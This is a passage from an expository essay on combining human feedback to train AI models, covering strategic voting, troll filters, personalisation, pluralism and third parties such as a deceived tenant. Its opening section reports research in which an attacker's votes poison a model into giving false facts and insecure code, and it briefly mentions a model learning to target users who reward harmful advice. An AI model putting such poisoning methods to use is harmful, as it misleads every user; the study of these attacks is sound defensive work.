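In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with an ordinary account, who could only ask questions and vote on the model's answers. After training on those votes, the model gave all users false information or insecure computer code. This result casts doubt on the assumptions that make training on users' votes look fairly safe, namely that other people's votes dilute any one person's and that such training changes mainly tone and style.

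In multiple-choice tests, the model picked a false statement about an imaginary animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company relying on such tests would have missed the problem. Diluting the attacker's examples didn't help much. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker's votes all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes are about other things and don't offset that shift.

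The experiments used open models with 7 billion parameters, trained directly on the votes without a separate reward model. In most tests the training set had 2,000 examples. A tenth came from the attacker, and the rest came from an existing dataset, not from live users. Most of the results came from KTO, a training method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The paper describes the effects with another method, DPO, as comparable, but its figures for DPO are much lower, at 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers.

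The effect was also weaker in most open answers under KTO. With the same amount of training, the model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions but did not repeat the false claims in its own words. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, poisoned content appeared in only 16% of answers.

Outsiders don't know how well this would work on a commercial assistant. Hillel and colleagues could not test companies' private safeguards. A company might cap the votes it takes from one account, or it might use a separate reward for correctness, as OpenAI says it does. Giving each person equal weight would limit the influence of a single account, but not of someone with hundreds of accounts.

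### Why it pays to exaggerate

Users can give strategic feedback without wishing anyone harm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, which we can restate with two users, Ana and Ben. Ana cares only about warmth and Ben only about brevity, and the company picks the answer with the higher total value.

| | Balanced answer | Very warm answer |
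|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana (its warmth) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Ben (its brevity) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value Ana reports if she claims to hate brevity | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with Ana's false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the company picks the balanced answer. Ana doesn't mind brevity, but if she claims to dislike it as much as she likes warmth, the very warm answer wins. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Ben gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single liar like this can destroy almost all achievable welfare, however many honest people take part. People can also exploit the max-min method, which favours the worst-off group, by exaggerating.

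Pooled training is also vulnerable to strategic feedback because it resembles the Borda rule, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. In the hallway example, two of the three neighbours who want blue could make it win by claiming to like red less than green.

For most users, one vote among millions changes so little that lying isn't worth the trouble. Organised groups have more reason to lie, and so do businesses that want an assistant to recommend them.

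### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one particular voter, if three conditions hold:

1. The rule picks a single winner from people's rankings, without using chance.
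2. At least three alternatives can win.
3. Voters may rank the alternatives in any order.

With only two alternatives, an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof. Allowing voting rules to use chance helps only a little. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on one voter or can choose only between two fixed alternatives.

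Kleine Buening and colleagues use these results to show that, without further assumptions about preferences, any strategyproof training method may deliver only 1/k of the achievable welfare, where k is the number of people. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite answer, and all of them like one other answer almost as much. Giving that shared answer produces nearly 100 times as much welfare as giving a dictator's favourite.

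### Taking the median

The theorem doesn't apply when preferences have a simple enough structure. Suppose five people want answers of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 400 words. The average is 180, and the person who wants 400 can raise it to 900 by asking for 4,000. The median, or middle value, stays at 150. She could move it only by asking for less than 150, which would make answers shorter.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to reward models in a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that makes the observed choices most probable. The method assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features such as warmth and brevity, and has three steps:

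1. Estimate from each person's own comparisons how much weight they give each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, find the median weight across people, and the range of medians that the margins of error allow.
3. Train the assistant to do as well as possible in the worst case within that range.

If the company knew everyone's weights exactly, lying would never pay. Because it has to estimate them, the guarantee is only approximate. Leaving out minor factors, the most that anyone can gain by lying is proportional to

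κ · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each person makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the assistant's possible behaviour poorly. Making four times as many comparisons halves the possible gain.

The welfare lost, compared with the best possible assistant, has an upper bound with two terms. The first arises because the median differs from the average. It is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of people, so it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from estimation errors and is proportional to k · √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each person makes. If the number of people doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. Paid annotators may be able to do that, but users who react to one message in a thousand can't.

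The method also assumes that the assistant can adjust every feature independently, for example by being both thorough and brief. The proof relies on the median approaching the average as more people take part, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the median student loses 1 point from reading about the grant, but the average gain is 3.2 points. An assistant that followed the median would leave the information out however many students gave feedback.

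### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the reward for exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. In their model, the assistant faces many questions with two possible answers each, and the company counts only which answer each person prefers. The company can follow the majority or use any other rule in which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Under such a rule, Ana can only hurt herself by voting for the answer she likes less.

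A random dictatorship, which lets a randomly chosen person decide each question, belongs to this family. Someone's report matters only if they are chosen, and then honesty gets them what they want. The company must fix each person's chance of selection in advance. A single model can replace the lottery by giving each answer with the right probability, which produces the same welfare on average.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to these rules because each question has only two answers and a person's welfare adds up across questions. A drawback is that a small group with an urgent need can lose to a majority that hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose an arbitrarily large share of achievable welfare in this way. The loss was limited in their four datasets, where such lopsided conflicts did not arise.

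They also prove that pooled training is itself strategyproof if two conditions hold: people always choose the answer they prefer, and the assistant later faces the same two-answer questions that people judged. The second condition does not hold in the hallway example, where supporters of blue gained by pretending to prefer green to red. If it did, the assistant would sometimes have to choose between green and red, and the lie would leave these neighbours worse off by getting them green more often. A real assistant can choose among all three colours every time and would seldom choose green, so they lose little by lying. The first condition matters because someone with a mild preference, who would naturally waver, can gain influence by always voting the same way.

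A company can also try to reward honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting each worker's weight over time so that honest workers gain more influence or pay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions older schemes that set payments when nobody can check the answers, some of which reward people for agreeing with each other. Such payment schemes suit annotators better than users, and rewarding agreement gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them.

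### Filtering out trolls

Changing the voting rule won't stop vandals, so companies also discard feedback they distrust. In 2022 Ju and colleagues tested ways of doing this with a small model that learned from users' labels to recognise unsafe messages. Half of the simulated users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The filters trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with users' labels on the rest. The most successful filter removed everything from users who disagreed with the model too often. It also removed other users' individual labels when they conflicted with the model's predictions. With helpers alone, the final model made errors on 4% of test messages. Trolls raised the error rate to 31%, and the filter brought it down to 12%.

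But only 54% of the feedback the filter removed came from trolling, so it removed nearly as much good feedback as bad. None of the six methods helped against "gaslight" trolls, who submit only disguised unsafe messages and mark them all as safe, and five made the results worse. In a separate test on BlenderBot 3 conversations, looking at a user's other messages did make it easier to spot poor messages.

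Losing good labels is tolerable when the question has a right answer and the model can still learn it from the remaining labels. The loss is more serious when people disagree about values. The filter counts people as reliable if they agree with a model trained on everyone's labels, so a sincere minority can look like trolls.

### How filters treat minorities

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) checked whether this happens, using two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people judged whether language was harmful, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

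The researchers tested three common filters that rely on people's answers. On the survey of workers, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that everyone was sincere. On the other dataset, two of the three did slightly better, but only when they removed less than a tenth of the people. The filters often removed sincere people who disagreed with the rest. Once they removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers moved away from those of the sincere group.

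Most spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which made their answers less random than those of sincere people. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with others often enough to look reliable. Both datasets are small and cover paid workers who may just have wanted to finish quickly, so they show little about attackers trying to influence a model.

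Dissenters can be the people a company most needs to hear. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that some of them know more about the subject or have a direct stake in it. It also cites a finding that combined labels match the opinions of white annotators better than those of Black annotators, who are underrepresented in typical pools.

*NUTMEG* (2025) filters feedback less crudely by estimating separate correct labels for the majority and a minority, so that consistent disagreement between them doesn't count as error. In simulations it recovered both groups' labels even though the minority supplied a quarter as much data. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% as the rate of spam rose from 0 to 25%. The method requires knowing which group each person belongs to, but a company may not know this about its users, and it may be inappropriate to ask.

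Another approach is to repeat or reword a question and check whether each person answers consistently. This can identify people who have no settled opinion without penalising those who have an unusual one. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts were not necessarily better, because this kind of filtering can remove sincere people who are unsure and keep liars who answer consistently.

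### When removing feedback is fair

A company that discards someone's feedback gives that person a weight of zero, usually without telling them. This is easier to justify by how the person behaved than by what they think. For example, the company has good grounds to discard feedback from hundreds of accounts controlled by one person, whatever they vote for. A thousand people downvoting a new model on the same day may look like an attack, but they could all sincerely prefer the old one. If so, the problem is that they react more often than other users, which the company can correct by reweighting their feedback.

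Disagreement is a fairer reason to remove feedback when a question has a checkable answer, such as who the South African president is. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should record and analyse disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience.

Some filters target harmful wishes instead of dishonesty. Shi and colleagues, for example, told the models that wrote their training answers to keep those answers safe, because users can sincerely want harmful content. A later section discusses whether such wishes should count.

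If a company can't tell a troll from a dissenter, it can limit how much any one person's feedback changes the model instead of deleting the feedback. This cap leaves the dissenter with as much influence as anyone else. But the troll also keeps some influence, and a patient attacker with many accounts could still do damage. The company would therefore need stricter checks on feedback that could teach the assistant false facts or insecure code than on feedback about its tone.

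## One shared model or a different one for each user

If Ana's feedback changed only her own assistant, she would gain nothing by pretending to hate brevity, and it wouldn't harm Ben if she did. The neighbours have to agree on one colour because they share a hallway, but Ana and Ben don't share their answers. A company could give each of them the assistant they want without looking for a common ranking.

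In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences fits an "average user" who may not exist and lets the preferences of a few thousand annotators shape answers for billions of people.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for giving each user a different model works only if people's differences are real preferences, a shared model serves many people badly, one person's model doesn't affect anyone else, and a company can learn what each person wants.

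Many differences between users are clearly real. Some people want a technical concept defined in a sentence, others want examples, and neither group is mistaken. But the same person also wants different things when exploring a subject and when facing a deadline. Gârbacea argues that a system should treat stable preferences differently from situational ones, since taste in style and level of expertise are fairly stable, whereas urgency depends on the situation. That seems right, but it also means a shared assistant could handle some of the variation by adapting to the request.

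The more choices a shared assistant makes for its users, the fewer of them it suits on every choice. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, so training favours directness. Suppose opinion also splits 60 to 40 on formality and on length, and the three preferences are unrelated. Then only about 22% of users are in the majority on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). This supports the claim that the average user hardly exists, though it doesn't show how much a mismatch harms users. Someone who wants a shorter answer can ask for one, but Gârbacea counts having to ask repeatedly as a burden, and adds that satisfied users have never tried anything better.

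Gârbacea also says that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible for a preference about how long a recipe should be. But the claim fails if the user sends the answer to someone else, or if other customers pay for the extra versions, as they would have paid to keep GPT-4o running for 0.1% of users. That cost may be small, because one existing system can serve thousands of adapters (small sets of extra parameters that modify a shared model) from a single graphics processor.

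Whether a company can learn what each person wants depends on the method and on how much the person reveals.

### Three ways to personalise

The simplest way to personalise an assistant is for the company to add text about the user to each request. Users write down what they want, or the assistant saves notes about them. The model stays the same, and users can correct the text if the company lets them see it. According to Gârbacea, though, summarising a long history loses detail, and such text changes a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning.

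A company can also give the reward model separate parameters for each user. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, write the reward as

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · φ(x, y)

This is a weighted sum, where φ lists the features of answer y to prompt x and θ_i lists the weight user i gives each feature. Suppose the features are warmth and brevity, so the warm answer to the panicking speaker is (1, 0) and the blunt one is (0, 1). If Ana's weights are (2, 0) and Ben's are (0, 2), the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that Ana will pick the warm answer 88% of the time and Ben will pick it 12% of the time. A pooled reward model fitted to equal numbers of their choices would score the two answers equally, just as it would if both users were indifferent.

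For a new user, the company has to estimate θ from a few choices. Sun and colleagues study a model that does this by reading examples of the person's choices, without retraining. They prove that a simple version, with one layer, will misjudge some people's preferences even with unlimited examples. The stronger a preference already is, the less a further increase changes a person's choices. Raising Ana's weight on warmth from 2 to 4 would raise her share of warm choices only from 88% to 98%. The simple model can't correct for this compression for everyone, so they propose also recording how long people take to choose. Their proof doesn't support their broader claim that adapting from choices alone is impossible in general. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to one person's choices would recover the weights, given enough varied comparisons, but few users make that many.

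Grouping similar users reduces the data needed from each. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) sorted 21 annotators of text summaries into two groups by their choices and trained a reward model for each group. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. All three results are so close to guessing that the test gives little evidence about whether grouping works.

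### A set of models that disagree as people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid identifying users at all. They train several reward models and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of models that prefer one equals the share of people who do. The error is

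average over prompts and pairs of (share of models − share of people)²

In the hallway example, 40% of the neighbours prefer red to blue, 60% prefer blue to green, and everyone prefers red to green. Two models combined can reproduce all three figures, if one ranks red, green, blue and has weight 0.4, and the other ranks blue, red, green and has weight 0.6. No single ranking can do this, because it treats every comparison as unanimous. The closest is blue, red, green, which is off by 40 percentage points on each of the two comparisons where the neighbours disagree.

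Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If a company could draw 25 people at random and build a reward model that reproduced each person's ranking, the expected error would be at most 0.01, however large the population. That error is equivalent to a gap of ten percentage points on every pair. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a company can drop the models that deviate most from the population with a limited loss of calibration.

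In practice, the first model is fitted to the shares of annotators who preferred each answer, and each later model is fitted to the remaining error, with the weights adjusted each time. On four datasets, one of which used judgments from other models, sets of two to four models were better calibrated on new prompts than any single ranking could be. Gains levelled off at around six models. The comparison somewhat overstates the sets' advantage, because it treats every preference of a single model as unanimous, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60% preference. The set adds several consistent points of view, each of which can be used to train a separate assistant.

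The method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, which rarely happens in live feedback. Matching how people split on each pair also doesn't guarantee matching how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits the population evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of half the population.

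### How well models predict one person's preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different person and accompanied by a list of what that person wanted from an answer. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one meeting the person's criteria and one deliberately avoiding them. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that met the criteria 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing.

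These figures don't measure personalisation, because the models saw nothing about the user. The models could beat guessing because what one person wants overlaps with what most people want. Human raters also found the rejected answers less helpful in general, by 0.4 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

Adding up to ten of the person's earlier posts made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn the posts into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it further. Given the true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time, partly because the answers had been built around those criteria. Still, the gap suggests that judging an answer against known wishes is much easier than inferring them from someone's history, which is a good reason to let users state what they want.

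Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied a narrower problem: people use rating scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80. The method takes the score r from a shared reward model and predicts user j's rating as

α_j · r + β_j

where β_j reflects how generous the user is and α_j how strongly their ratings respond to the score. A few ratings give unreliable estimates of both, so PEBS moves each estimate towards the population average:

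estimate = ω · (user's own value) + (1 − ω) · (population average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much people really differ, and V is the uncertainty about this user, which shrinks as they rate more answers. For generosity, Raj's figures from the PRISM data put τ² at about 116 and V at about 552 divided by the number of ratings. The user's own value therefore gets a weight of 0.17 after one rating, 0.51 after five and 0.81 after 20. If someone's first five ratings average 20 points above the shared model's prediction, PEBS estimates that they are about 10 points more generous than average.

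Across 1,394 people, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale (8.6%). The reduction was 5.9% when it predicted ratings in a conversation it had not seen. Another method, which matches users to learned types, reduced the error by 8.1% on that test. This is better evidence for grouping users than the study of 21 annotators. PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of users, and it did not beat the shared model until it had five ratings from a person.

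Most of the gain came from learning which users rate generously. Correcting only for generosity reduced the error by 7.5%, and much of that reduction remained even when Raj scrambled the reward scores so that they carried no information. Raising or stretching all of a person's scores doesn't change their order, so PEBS can't improve predictions of which answer someone prefers, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%.

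Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained how people used the scale. Only the link between gender and generosity survived a correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Demographics could still affect which answers people prefer, but a company that personalised by them would mostly be guessing. Ali and colleagues found only modest differences between models trained on different groups' feedback, and Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

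### Three kinds of pluralism

Giving each user a different assistant is one of several ways to respect disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. Overton pluralism, named after the range of views a society finds acceptable (the Overton window), means presenting the range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means being able to answer from a chosen viewpoint. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a given population would. Raj takes up these three kinds of pluralism, as do Halpern and colleagues.

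Suppose someone asks whether assisted dying should be legal, in a country where 65% of people say yes and 35% say no.

| Kind of pluralism | What the assistant does | What the company has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the case from personal autonomy, religious objections, and the worry that ill people will feel pressure to die | Which positions are reasonable |
| Steerable | Argues from a Catholic viewpoint for a user who asks for one, and from a libertarian viewpoint for another | Which viewpoint the user wants |
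| Distributional | Argues for legalisation in 65% of conversations and against it in 35% | What share of people hold each view |

The Overton answer helps someone who is still deciding, and the steerable one helps someone preparing for a debate. The distributional assistant handles this question poorly because it gives each user only one side, chosen by chance. It makes more sense for writing stories or generating images, where Halpern and colleagues recommend it for variety. They also caution that a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, may be better than mirroring the population's views on highly contested issues.

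Steerability, which lets users choose the viewpoint an assistant takes, is the only approach that lets a company avoid combining people's preferences, and it does so only after the user has chosen. Most people who ask about assisted dying would be well served by an assistant that presents a range of views by default and argues for one on request. The company would still have to decide which views to include.

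### Objections and limits

An assistant that adapts to its user may also adapt to the user's mistakes. Gârbacea proposes keeping facts the same for everyone, exposing users to other views, and learning how they want the assistant to personalise, since many people don't want to hear only views like their own. A shared assistant can have the opposite problem of making users' writing more alike. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

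These safeguards work better for checkable errors than for emphasis, which Gârbacea includes among the things an assistant may adapt. If an assistant has learned that the woman with the café plan likes encouragement, it could tell her only true things and still leave out the rent. Personal profiles also make sycophancy harder to contain. The model Williams and colleagues trained could pick out the few users who rewarded harmful advice, and a profile would make that easier.

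Fitting a model to each user also puts privacy at risk. Gârbacea warns that seemingly harmless preferences about style and subject can reveal someone's politics, health or sexual orientation. The proposed remedies are to collect only what is necessary and to let users see, correct and delete their profiles. Simpler methods also need less information. Choosing one of six ready-made assistants reveals far less than a model fitted to years of conversations. But the companies that want the most accurate predictions will have the strongest reason to collect more data.

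New users have no history to learn from, and most existing users leave little explicit feedback. Users of Meta's chatbot give about one heart per thousand messages, so an average user would send about 5,000 messages before giving five. Gârbacea suggests asking users a few well-chosen questions, and their follow-up messages could also help. Until the company learns a user's preferences, it has to use a default. In Raj's formula, a user with no ratings has an ω of zero, so the prediction is the population average. Other people's preferences therefore still decide how the assistant treats anyone who says little about their own.

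Other decisions have to be common because their effects reach beyond the user. If one person wants help harassing a neighbour, the neighbour gains nothing from knowing that the assistant was personalised. Gârbacea proposes three levels of freedom:

- Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise can adapt freely.
- Value-laden or sensitive topics, and conversations with vulnerable people, need safeguards such as openness about what the assistant has learned and a way to correct it.
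- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm should be the same for everyone.

Under this principle, users could freely change whatever mainly affects them, but the topic or feature alone doesn't always determine who is affected. Users could choose the tone, for example, but a harsh tone in an email to an employee affects the employee. A company would have to consider what the answer is for as well as which feature the user wants to change.

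Before Gârbacea's paper, Kirk (who led the work on PRISM) and other researchers proposed a policy framework for such limits in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). Halpern and colleagues cite that paper in arguing for a small set of models instead of one per user, because extreme personalisation can reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. A small set is also easier to inspect, because a company can test eight assistants for dangerous answers before release, but not a separate one for every user. However, some people will find that none of the eight suits them.

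People also disagree about the limits. One user may want fewer refusals and another more, but when a refusal protects a third person, the company can't resolve the disagreement by giving each user the rule they prefer.

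## People other than users, and who may decide

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave early so that he can sell the flat, but the law gives her two more months. He asks an assistant for a letter that will make her think she has to be out by Friday. The assistant writes a convincing one, and he gives it a thumbs-up. His approval is sincere, and he knows what the letter will do. The tenant gives no feedback because she never saw the conversation.

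Reweighting the feedback would not help her, because none of it records her reaction to the letter. Even if she uses the same assistant, she rates only her own conversations. Refusing him isn't paternalism, because the refusal is for her good, not his.

### Who has a claim to be counted

The landlord is a user, and the tenant is someone his conversation affects. Many conversations together can also change the work of a teacher who has never opened the assistant. The public has a stake in things such as fair elections, which no single conversation noticeably damages. The company has interests too. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists among its goals both preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting OpenAI itself, according to the copy in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*.

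The all-affected principle in political theory is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Conitzer and colleagues start from a version of this principle. Their "stakeholder population" is everyone an AI system will affect, and ideally the system's training would consider all their preferences. Because nobody can ask them all, a company could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them.

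The argument for the principle is that the tenant loses her home because of the letter whether or not she is a customer, so her not being a customer is a poor reason to ignore the loss.

One objection to the all-affected principle is that it includes too many people. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected depends on what gets decided, so applying the principle consistently would give almost everyone in the world a say in almost everything. Another objection is that some effects give nobody a claim. If the assistant improves one person's job application, the other applicants are slightly worse off, but they have no right to weaker competition. The tenant's case is different because the letter deceives her out of something that belongs to her. Deciding which effects matter therefore requires a theory of what people owe each other, which the principle doesn't provide.

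There is also a strong case for putting users first. They made the request, they know what it is for, and in most conversations nearly all the consequences fall on them. An assistant that weighed everyone's interests before answering would be like a lawyer who keeps interrupting her client to argue the other side's case. It would also often misjudge those interests, because it hears only one account. A landlord, for example, might not mention that the tenant has already agreed to leave on Friday.

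But a good lawyer won't forge a document for her client either. Her loyalty is acceptable partly because the other side can hire a lawyer too, but the tenant may have nobody to represent them. *What are human values* (2024) makes a different argument. It suggests that values collected from many people may guide an assistant better than simply following whoever gives the instructions, because that person may not know everything that matters in the situation. That is plausible for someone who would welcome being told what they had missed, but the landlord already knows what matters here.

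The most workable arrangement seems to be letting users decide how an answer should help them, while other people's claims limit the harm it may do. For example, a rule against deceptive threats protects a tenant even if nobody asks her to rank answers. Cases where harming someone is legitimate are harder. An honest bad review can ruin a restaurant, but the owner's loss is no reason to refuse to help write it.

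### Sincere wishes that might not count

John Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up everyone's gains and losses, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards a sadist doesn't require helping him hurt someone. Harsanyi still counted the sadist's other preferences.

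Excluding malicious enjoyment can change the result. Suppose 1,000 users each get 1 point of enjoyment from a cruel joke about a named schoolgirl, who loses 500 points. The total is 500 points in favour of the joke, but excluding the users' enjoyment leaves only her loss.

Harsanyi's rule would not stop the landlord, though. He bears the tenant no ill will and would be just as happy if she left for a better home. Much of the harm that users might do to others is likewise a side effect of ordinary wishes. Motives are also hard to identify. A company that sees only a thumbs-up can't tell whether the user was malicious or amused, and what looks like envy of an overpaid boss may be a fair complaint about pay.

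In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. In his example, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who don't swim support the pool because they admire athletes or think theatres immoral. If the town counts their views, each swimmer benefits from other people's approval as well as from their own wish to swim, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. He worried most about despised groups, because their wishes would count for less in practice.

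If ten people want an assistant's help with a speech for a wedding between two men, and a hundred strangers think nobody should get such help, the strangers would win a majority vote, even though the speech has no effect on their lives.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that counting strangers' preferences is not double counting. Each stranger's preference counts once, and ignoring it means it doesn't count at all. Dworkin's rule also excludes kind external preferences, such as a rich student's wish that the assistant mention the Pell Grant for the sake of poorer students.

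Applied strictly, the rule would require AI companies to discard most of the input that could give non-users a voice. Users mostly judge answers to their own requests, so their feedback is largely personal. Annotators and people in public surveys judge answers to someone else's request, so much of their feedback is external. A narrower version of the rule would discard only people's views about conversations that don't affect them. It would exclude the views of the hundred strangers but keep the tenant's wish not to be deceived.

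Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends filtering preferences before combining them, instead of only blocking bad results afterwards. He argues that we take preferences seriously because we respect people, and that the same respect is a reason to leave out preferences that degrade them. People also do some of this filtering themselves when they have to defend a demand in public, because they tend to drop the parts they can't defend, but a user who gives a thumbs-up in a private chat doesn't have to defend it to anyone.

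To filter out deceptive letters, a company can delete the landlord's thumbs-up from the training data, or keep it and discourage such letters with a separate rule or reward. Neither method worked perfectly in Meta's training on hearts, and filtering also had mixed results in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

In practice, the company's staff filter the feedback themselves, or they instruct contractors or prompt a language model to do it. Unlike the impartial planner Harsanyi imagined, a company has a commercial interest in what it excludes, and could describe a campaign against one of its decisions as resentment. Excluding feedback because of what an answer would do to someone is safer than excluding it because of the user's supposed motives, since outsiders can check effects more easily. But the company still judges which effects are serious enough to justify exclusion.

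### Four sources of authority

A decision is legitimate, roughly, if who made it and how they made it give the people bound by it reason to accept it, even when they would have chosen differently. A company could therefore pick excellent rules and still lack legitimacy.

| Source of the rules | Who has a say | Main strength | Effect on the landlord's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Users who react | Comes from real use | Training rewards it |
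| Public consultation | A sample that can include non-users | Can hear people whom the assistant affects | Depends on whether the organisers ask about such cases |
| A company's written principles | Mainly the company's staff | Outsiders can read and criticise them | Forbidden if the company decides so |
| Law | Legislators and courts | Binds the company as well | Illegal in some countries |

### What feedback buttons let people say

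Millions of people can give user feedback, but Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) argue in *Constraining Participation* that the feedback buttons keep it from being the most democratic of these sources. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and examined what the interface allowed. People could rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, compare a regenerated answer with the first one, or write a comment. They could not give feedback without first using ChatGPT, discuss it with other users through the buttons, or submit it as a group. They also could not change it later, for example to withdraw a thumbs-up for a drafted message they regretted sending.

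Simple feedback was also the most common. In the survey, 76% of people had used the thumbs and 29% had written a comment. The most common reason for commenting was to contribute to AI development, and concerns about social or ethical matters were the least common of the listed reasons. Only 11% of commenters had heard back from OpenAI. People who had never used any of the three options most often said they didn't know about them.

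Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design makes people think of feedback as a way to improve performance. That contrasts sharply with ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI asked for reports of risks and harms and held a competition for them. But the survey had no comparison group with a different interface, and the respondents may simply have cared more about performance. They also don't represent ChatGPT's users then or now, since over three-quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 41% had used AI or data-science tools in some depth before ChatGPT. The claim that the buttons shut out groups and non-users doesn't depend on the survey, because anyone could see it from the screen.

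Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the shopping site eBay on a redesign that addresses part of this, described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They examined 32 AI products that ask users for feedback, and 24 eBay experts rated a selection of them on 11 criteria, such as how easy the feedback tool is to find and how clear its wording is. The common problems were tools that were hard to find, unclear terms, and little thought about what users gain from responding. The team then built a prototype meant to make feedback quick and flexible for users while giving product teams more detail, and tested it with 13 buyers and sellers in the United States.

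More detailed feedback would help a company understand why someone disliked an answer, but the prototype is for people who use the product, so the tenant could not use it to report the letter. Cooper and Zafiroglu go further and propose lasting channels through which affected groups and institutions can discuss what AI systems are for, starting with workshops in fields such as education, healthcare and journalism. A tenants' association could then tell a company that its assistant was writing false eviction notices, and perhaps question whether it should write legal threats at all. Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge that such channels cost money and need someone to turn the discussions into changes to a model.

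### Principles that the company writes down

Written principles can limit what feedback teaches an assistant. In constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues describe how a language model repeatedly picks a principle and revises its answer to fit, and the revised answers become training examples. A model then compares two answers using some of the principles, and its probability of choosing one over the other becomes a label for training a reward model. The principles replace people's judgments for some of the comparisons.

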